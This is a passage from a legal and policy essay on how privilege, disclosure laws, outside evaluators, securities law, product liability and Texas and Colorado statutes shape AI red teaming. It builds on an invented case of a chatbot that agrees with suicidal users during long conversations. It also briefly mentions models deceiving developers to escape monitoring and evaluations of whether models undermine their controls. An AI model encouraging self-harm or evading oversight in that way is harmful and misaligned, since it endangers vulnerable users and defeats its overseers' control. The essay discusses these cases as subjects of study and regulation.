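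An AI company investigating a user's death would be in a similar position. Its staff would have to read the conversation, find out why the safeguards failed and tell the engineers what to change. If they followed the same advice to avoid a written report, later engineers could be left without an explanation of the fault.

### Milder effects on tests before a breach

Most of the lawyers interviewed agreed that penetration tests and risk assessments were hard to withhold. Several said that part of their job was therefore to prevent reports that made the client's security look bad. One complained of assessments covered in red warnings, which he called "a plaintiff's dream", and said he had told a team to leave a terrible one as a draft. Another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. A third removed dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines but passed the report on.

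The lawyers suspected, with some reason, that testing firms exaggerated dangers to win more work. But a client who never receives a bad report can't act on it, and one who receives a milder version may put off a repair the tester thought urgent.

Most people interviewed didn't think companies were skipping tests for fear of lawsuits. They believed preventing a breach was worth far more than avoiding an awkward document. One lawyer also thought an assessment was very unlikely to identify the weakness that later caused a breach. But some worried that the lack of privilege discouraged thorough testing or frank reports.

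That reassuring estimate may apply less well to AI. Red teamers look for the harms that plaintiffs sue over, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. If they find a failure and the company launches anyway, millions of people may use the product, so a later injury could easily match the finding. An AI company may therefore have more reason than a hacked retailer to worry about what its testers write before a launch.

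Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common these practices are or what causes them. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists and recommendations from other interviewees, and they did not speak to companies' own general counsel. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, though they later sent their findings to the participants for correction. Investigators also had a commercial interest in defending reports, and nobody measured whether companies without reports suffered more breaches afterwards. The accounts are still persuasive evidence that lawyers discourage reports, because many lawyers described doing so themselves and investigators who disliked the practice described the same thing.

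### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

A dispute over research at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, raised the question of when a lawyer's advice about internal research goes too far. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents during pre-trial discovery and later demanded them back as privileged. The documents contained messages in which Meta's researchers passed on advice from its lawyers.

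On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not withhold four documents containing researchers' messages. Two of them, according to her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, described advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable at their stage of development, because government investigators might use the findings. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Other plaintiffs were already suing Meta over similar harms when the researchers wrote these messages, between November 2022 and July 2023.

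Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client can't keep legal advice secret if he sought it to commit a crime or fraud. She read the exception as also covering other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. The District had to show only probable cause, which is much less than proof. She did not decide whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

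Williams refused to reconsider, and wrote that Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). But the same month, a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). These were probably the same four documents, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Amicus Brief Meta Platforms Inc v. District of Columbia* lists a federal order from that week on "Four Meta Documents".

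In July 2026 the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's ruling, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Meta had asked for an unusual form of early review that required it to show a "clear and indisputable" right to relief, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*, so the court could deny the petition without deciding that Williams was right.

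The disagreement matters because lawyers routinely tell employees to be careful about what they write. The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported Meta, cited a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Telling a tester to leave out guesses she can't support is ordinary advice, but having her remove a well-supported finding because investigators might read it is much closer to what Williams described. Many of the edits in the breach interviews fall between the two.

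In a later trial, state governments told a federal jury that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to reduce the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". He replied, "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. If he really didn't know, the editing had kept the information from the person best placed to act on it.

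In a 2021 interview, a senior Meta executive denied that the company had commissioned research and then buried the results. The District argued that Meta had waived privilege because it could not make such claims while withholding documents that contradicted them. Williams also rejected this argument, because the executive had not revealed any specific legal advice and the District had not alleged that Meta made its public statements to gain an advantage in litigation. By this reasoning, an AI company can make general claims about its careful testing without losing privilege. It takes a greater risk if it publishes details from a privileged report, although these would be much more informative.

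### A special privilege for self-testing

Some scholars think a company shouldn't need a lawyer to keep an honest assessment private. In 2016, Kosseff proposed a "cybersecurity privilege" that would cover communications with security professionals, including audits done before any breach. He argued that the current rules create a "perverse incentive system", in which helping a lawyer prepare for a lawsuit gets more protection than fixing a security problem. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, later proposed a similar privilege that an opponent could overcome by showing a substantial need for the material.

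American courts have also considered a broader privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings from the estate of a patient who had died. He reasoned that doctors would not criticize one another's work frankly if plaintiffs could use their remarks. Many courts have since rejected the privilege or kept it narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit declined to apply it to a ship operator's routine safety reviews, because companies have good reasons to carry out such reviews anyway, including avoiding lawsuits.

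The breach interviews fit that reasoning fairly well. Schwarcz and colleagues found that fear of disclosure seriously damaged investigations after a breach but did much less to discourage testing beforehand. They therefore propose a privilege only for incident response. It would cover a company's internal discussions and its dealings with outside experts, whether or not a lawyer took part, and the company could share its report with insurers and regulators without losing protection. They also suggest barring plaintiffs from using a company's later improvements as proof that its earlier security was poor.

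Their proposal deliberately excludes tests done before an incident, so it would not protect red teaming before a launch. They worry that a broader privilege would hide whether a company had taken reasonable precautions and lead companies to route ordinary security records through consultants to keep them secret.

The choice is harder for AI. A privilege for red teaming would reduce the legal risk of looking for danger, which could encourage deeper tests and franker reports, but it would also reduce the penalty for finding a danger and launching anyway. In the invented case, the family might never see the clearest evidence that the executive had known about the fault. There was little sign in the interviews that companies were avoiding tests, which is a reason to hesitate before granting the privilege. But nobody has done a similar study of AI developers, whose findings may be more damaging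 to them in court.

Schwarcz and colleagues would pair the privilege they propose with a duty to disclose. A company could analyze a breach in private, but it would have to preserve the technical evidence and reveal standard facts about the breach. Under a similar arrangement for red teaming, the family could get the transcripts of the ten long conversations and the date of the test, while the tester's guesses about why the chatbot failed and how much worse it could get would stay private.

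## Rules that require test results to be disclosed

Privilege lets a company keep some test results from people who sue it, but disclosure laws require a company to report certain results whether or not anyone sues. Two American states have passed such laws for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, duties under the AI Act have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025.

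### What the AI laws require

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | AI Act and its Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Frontier developers, with the main duties above the same revenue threshold | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
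| What | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | A safety framework, risk documents and filings with the state | Detailed records of tests, results and safeguards |
| To whom | The public, with summaries on internal use for the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, with a shorter public version where the risks call for one |
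| What may be left out | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Broadly as in California | From the public version, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Whether a test is required | Only what the company's own framework promises | Only what the company's own framework promises | Yes, including adversarial testing |
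| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the EU requires red teaming outright. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce large-scale risks. A large developer in California must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, so it writes its own testing requirement. If it promised forty hours of expert attacks, the law would require it to deliver them, which gives it another reason to keep its promises vague.

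New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, in June 2025, that would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments appear to have removed the record-keeping duty. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Polk describes the remaining duty as implementing, publishing and adhering to a framework, which is much the same as California's.

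The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, while California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. The Commission gained the power to impose its fines in August 2026.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model that explains how they tested it and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to judge whether the company scored the answers sensibly, and random selection stops the company from picking only good examples. The public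 gets only a high-level description of the results.

California's summaries reveal much less. *California SB 53* (2025) does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, which the attorney general could later compare with the published version.

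Developers in California must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty doesn't apply if the deception happened in an evaluation designed to bring it out, so a red team doesn't create a reportable incident by eliciting it in such a test.

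### A finding that falls outside the law

Suppose the company with the invented chatbot is a large developer in California, and its tester has found that the chatbot agrees with a suicidal user in three of ten all-night conversations. SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish this finding. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers only certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A fault that contributed to sixty suicides in sixty homes would not qualify, because the suicides would be separate incidents.

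The company could publish a long, accurate system card about biological weapons and cyberattacks, comply fully with SB 53, and still leave out the fault that worries its tester most. A separate California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It doesn't require them to test whether the protocol works.

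The EU's definition is looser and covers serious harm to public health that can spread at scale, so a developer with millions of users might have to assess how its model responds to people in distress. But the Code concentrates on four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and developers have some discretion over which other risks to include.

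The California law may still matter in court. Its preamble states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This statement of intent creates no right to sue, but a plaintiff's lawyer can present a developer's published framework to a jury as another promise the developer made.

### What outside evaluators may publish

A large developer in California must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments. The law doesn't set the terms of their work, so companies and evaluators negotiate those by contract. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices, and the evaluators published enough about their contracts for readers to compare them.

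Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. It gave six METR employees company equipment and desks but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their publications. That is a real change from the older terms under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. Those terms let Anthropic block the review altogether, but it came out five days after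 the announcement, and Anthropic made no redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. It may be an excellent way to find dangers, since the people who read the findings can fix the model, but it gives the public little information.

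Apollo Research and Transluce will write public reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.

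| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, assessment of November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended heavily on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable; also anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How the redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something |
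| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access it asked for and didn't get, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

The rule on staff conversations could matter a great deal. If an engineer told Apollo's team over lunch that somebody had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm its employees' most awkward remarks.

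Transluce can't publish results on internal models, which would include a model that OpenAI never releases. If an evaluator working on those terms had found the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the public would not have learned of them from its report. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A bad result would therefore reach people with authority, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue in a later lawsuit that nobody senior knew.

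Both companies can also affect when results are published. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, and that it wants time to fix problems before the public sees them. As with bug bounties, some delay keeps criminals from learning about a flaw before it is fixed. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce commits to giving developers advance notice of security flaws that attackers could exploit and engineers can fix. The policy puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. Publicity is unlikely to make a chatbot that encourages suicide more dangerous, so secrecy about it is much harder to justify.

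Critics of OpenAI's program focused on access. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

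Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides what they may see, and the two expect to work together again in 2027. An evaluator that published something harsh might worry about not being invited back. But refusing to invite back a well-known critic would look bad, and Transluce has promised to tell readers what OpenAI turned down.

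### What the public version of a report left out

METR's work at Anthropic is the clearest evidence so far of what an outside reader can add. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) agreed, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but found the report's own evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", which a member of the public reading the summary could not have noticed.

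The next report, in August, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop them faster than it can test them. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but still short of a doubling. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

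METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also thought that a figure of "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

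Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. A prosecutor would probably struggle to call this misleading under SB 53, which has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a law that requires only summaries will lead companies to publish many accurate sentences like this one that are less informative than the documents they summarize.

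METR then faced the same difficulty itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The team had spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff, but had not asked for or received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its conclusion, list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, and say how much they mattered. The public therefore has to trust METR more than it would like, though it knows far more than it did from the August report.

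The redactions may have been justified, because a method for speeding up AI research is valuable to competitors and some people think spreading it would be dangerous. These reasons would rarely apply to the evidence behind a finding about suicidal users, which an evaluator could usually publish after anonymizing the transcripts.

### What a company must tell its investors

On November 10, five days after METR's two reports, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In the amendment, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This gave investors a clearer warning than readers of the August report had received, though the timing doesn't prove that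 METR prompted the change.

Securities law is a newer way for test results to become public. A company's filing for investors must describe its material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company doesn't have to run tests for this purpose, and the filing doesn't normally include test results. But under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the filing, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and bankers can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, which gives them a reason to ask what the red team found.

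A finding is especially awkward if the company describes a danger as something that might happen when it already has. In March 2018, Google staff discovered that a bug in the company's social network, Google+, had left users' private data open to outside software developers. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would invite regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly filings, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a suit by investors go ahead because warning of a risk that has already come about can mislead people. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

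The wording of Anthropic's statement therefore matters legally as well as scientifically. If internal records showed that the company had already observed the acceleration, an investor who lost money could argue that the filing described an existing fact as an expectation. METR's view that the threshold had plausibly been crossed is far from enough to show that the company had already observed the acceleration.

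Securities law protects people who buy shares, which limits its use as a safety rule. Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry can cover belongs in the filing because investors could lose everything. The fault in the hypothetical chatbot might lead to several deaths and still not be material to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless it endangered a major product or could bring many lawsuits. The law also does nothing for the users of a private company whose shares outsiders cannot buy.

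Companies also respond to the risk of investor suits by warning about nearly everything that could go wrong. An investor who reads a filing that lists forty risks learns little about which ones seriously worry the testers.

### Europe's new product liability rules

In most EU countries, a family suing over a chatbot has had no equivalent of pre-trial discovery, in which each side must hand over internal documents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive changes this for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Chatbots already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantially modified chatbot can count as a new product.

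The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive makes the manufacturer strictly liable for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and loss of personal data caused by a defect. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

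Suppose the invented company launches its chatbot in Germany in January 2027, and a man there kills himself after an overnight conversation with it. His family would have to give the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, and the transcript might be enough. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, most obviously the tester's report, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge could restrict who sees any trade secrets in the report.

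If the company refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The company could try to rebut the presumption, but without the documents it had refused to produce. The family would still have to prove that the defect caused the death. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, however, the court could presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the family showed that they were likely.

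This remedy works only if the company has something to withhold. A company that never tested long conversations can truthfully say it has no report. Under the directive, a product is also presumed defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A family might argue that the adversarial testing duty in Article 55 of the AI Act is such a requirement. The company would reply that Article 55 deals with large-scale risks, not with how a chatbot treated one man. No court seems to have decided the point.

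### Whether a known failure makes a product defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful the company was. Red-team results matter because they are evidence of how the product behaves. For example, they might show a chatbot agreeing with a suicidal man that his family would be better off without him, which few people would expect it to do.

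The result also weakens one defense against liability, which requires the manufacturer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was sold, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If a tester found the fault before the sale, it was discoverable. The standard is objective, so a company that didn't look can't rely on its own ignorance. A rival's published system card describing the same failure could also defeat the defense, so one developer's disclosure adds to what the others are expected to know.

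In the United States, the result would help plaintiffs in a different way, as evidence that a safer design was possible. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Plaintiffs often struggle to find an alternative that would have worked, but in the invented case the engineers supplied one when they estimated that a repair would take five weeks.

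Developers seriously object that red teamers can make any general-purpose model misbehave. If every known failure were a defect, every such product would be defective, and the most thoroughly tested one would look worst because it had the longest list of failures. A court can answer this objection by looking at how the tester produced the failure. When a model explains how to make a poison only after an expert has spent forty hours disguising the request, the result is weak evidence that an ordinary product falls short of what people expect. The all-night conversation is stronger evidence, because the tester did only what a lonely user might do. A court should also ask how often the failure happened and how much less useful a repair would have made the model.

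Publishing the failure wouldn't release the company from liability in Europe. Under the directive's recitals, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. If a company stated in its system card that the chatbot becomes unreliable after several hours, a court could still find that the public was entitled to a more reliable product.

### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

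Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that companies may test less if they must publish what they learn. The federal rule on lead paint in American homes shows how this might work. Since the 1990s, sellers of older houses have had to tell buyers about any lead paint they know of, but they don't have to test for it, so a seller who has never tested has nothing to report. A law can prevent this by requiring the test as well, as New York City did for software that employers use in hiring.

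New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign.

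Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The rest may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide whether their own tools do that. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might have concluded that a manager has the final say, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

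Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have decided that the law didn't cover them. Others may have stopped using the tool, which would be a success for the law. The researchers could see only what employers published, so they couldn't measure how many had kept an audit private or avoided one.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints about the tools in two years, partly because calls to its helpline were often misdirected. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place. Job applicants also can't easily complain about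 software they don't know an employer is using.

Frontier AI developers can less easily claim that disclosure rules don't cover them. There are only a few of them, they are well known, and their revenue is harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially assists" a manager. But SB 53 leaves them most of the choices about which risks to assess and how hard to test for them. A capable model may also fall below the compute threshold if its developer found a way to train it with less compute.

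A disclosure rule for chemical companies failed in a different way. Since 1977 American law has required them to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if they obtain information that a chemical poses a substantial risk, but this duty doesn't require them to run tests. In 1991 the agency offered capped fines to companies that searched their files for studies they should have reported, and it received more than 10,000 studies. The duty to disclose evidently hadn't stopped the companies from testing their products, but they had failed to report what they learned or had persuaded themselves that they didn't have to.

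Neither the chemical studies nor the hiring audits show how many tests a disclosure law prevents, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Both suggest that companies respond to these laws mainly when deciding what counts as reportable. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to test anyway, so the larger danger may be that they run narrower tests or write blander summaries. The EU's random samples address this more directly than California's summaries do, because a company that must submit five raw conversations has less control over how they sound. Even so, an official reading answers to single messages about self-harm could not tell how the chatbot responds hours into a conversation.

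## Laws that protect companies and researchers who test

A safe harbor can change how much a finding costs a company. Suppose the invented chatbot has been on sale for a year and its fault has already hurt several people. If nobody tests for the fault, the company expects to pay those people $2 million, because few of them can prove what went wrong, and to pay $5 million to people hurt later. A test would find the fault, but the report would raise the expected payments for past injuries to $6 million. A repair would cost $4 million and prevent the later injuries. If the company found the fault but didn't repair it, it would expect to pay $12 million for the later injuries instead of $5 million, because juries punish companies that knew about a fault.

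The table leaves out the price of the test and shows the company's expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Doesn't test | Tests and repairs | Tests and leaves the fault | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 2 + 5 = 7 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 12 = 18 | Don't test |
| No liability for a fault the company found by testing | 7 | 4 | 0 | Test and leave the fault |
| No liability for past injuries if the company found the fault and repaired it | 7 | 4 | 18 | Test and repair |
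| The same condition, but the company still pays the $2 million it would have owed without the report | 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 18 | Test and repair |

A safe harbor that doesn't require repairs leaves future users worse off than having no safe harbor, because the company gains financially from finding the fault and has no reason to fix it. The last rule gets the fault fixed and leaves the injured users no worse off than if the company had never looked. But under that rule testing is worth only $1 million to the company, compared with $3 million under the more generous rule, so the company would not fund a search that cost more than $1 million.

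Lawmakers can also make the protection conditional on a set standard of testing, so that a company can't qualify with the kind of narrow test that paid off in the earlier cost example. They can require the company to report the fault, which lets an official check the repair and competitors look for the same problem, though it also gives injured people's lawyers more information to use. A safe harbor matters less before a launch, because a company that finds and fixes a fault by then has usually hurt nobody.

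### The Texas testing defense

Texas was among the first states to make red teaming part of a legal defense. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since January 1, 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide. A company sued by the attorney general for a penalty "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

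That clause doesn't require the company to repair anything, tell anyone or stop selling the product. It sets no standard for the test or deadline for the discovery. On a literal reading, a company could find a violation in March, continue it until the attorney general sued in December, and win by producing the March report.

A neighboring clause protects a company that discovers the violation through feedback from anyone who believes one has occurred. That feedback could include a victim's complaint, or even the attorney general's own warning letter. A judge would probably resist a reading that let nearly every defendant escape, perhaps by deciding that the legislature meant to protect only companies that act on what they discover, though the text doesn't include that condition.

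Under a separate provision of the chapter, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general can't sue if, in that time, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. The testing defense, as written, doesn't require the company to fix the problem.

The defense is also poorly suited to the violations it covers. Most of the bans that apply to private companies depend on intent, and a company usually knows its own intent without red teaming. A tester who finds that a chatbot agrees with a suicidal user has found a dangerous fault, but not a violation unless the company intended that result. The defense might help a large company that discovers what a rogue team has built, or a business that learns what its supplier's product was designed to do.

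The chapter also presumes that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although none of its bans mentions reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier, stricter bill that would have imposed such a duty. The testing defense would have made more sense in that bill, since a company can easily break a duty of care without knowing it.

The defense applies only to the attorney general's actions under that section. The chapter gives private people no right to sue, but the family in the chatbot case could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, where the testing defense would not apply. The attorney general can't seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so the defense adds no protection for faults found before launch. After launch, the penalty for a single violation is at most $200,000, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.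 For a large developer, protection from such a penalty is worth much less than protection from one jury verdict.

Using the defense could even hurt the company, which would have to show the attorney general the test and might then struggle to withhold it from a family suing over the same fault. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can also demand a description of any "known limitations" of the system, and testing adds to the limitations the company knows about.

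The law firm DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) advised companies to prepare testing protocols and template documents, including ones for red teaming. The act also set up a 36-month "sandbox" program in which approved companies can test AI products without some of the usual state licenses. These companies must report on performance and consumer feedback every quarter, and the state can remove them if the risks become too great. The act's red-teaming defense has no reporting requirement.

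### Colorado's find-and-cure defense

Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. According to the text in CounselStack's *Colorado Statutes* (2024), the act also gave a defense to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation as a result of adversarial testing or red teaming, as NIST defines or uses those terms. The defense also covered violations discovered through feedback, but only if the company had encouraged users or business customers to give it.

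To use the defense, a company had to fix the problem and also comply with NIST's risk framework or a comparable one, according to *Colorado AI Act*, a compliance guide. The same act separately required companies to tell the attorney general about known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. A company that found discrimination and carried on would have had no defense, and it would have had a report showing that it knew.

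The act never took effect, so nobody found out whether this worked. Businesses complained that it was too complex, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law mostly requires companies to notify people when software helps decide something important about them, explain bad outcomes and offer a human review.

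Colorado's replacement law dropped the affirmative defenses along with the duty of reasonable care. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this loss matters less than it seems, because companies now have clearer rules to follow and less need for "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". That is fair for the new duties, such as sending notices, which a company can check without a red team. But the state also gave up a rule that would have rewarded companies for finding discrimination and ending it.

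Until 2030, the new law gives companies 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The attorney general can withhold this grace period from a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The old defense could protect a company that found a violation through testing and then fixed it, but under the new law a company that found one the same way could lose its grace period if it took too long to fix the problem.

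### Older protections for data security and pollution

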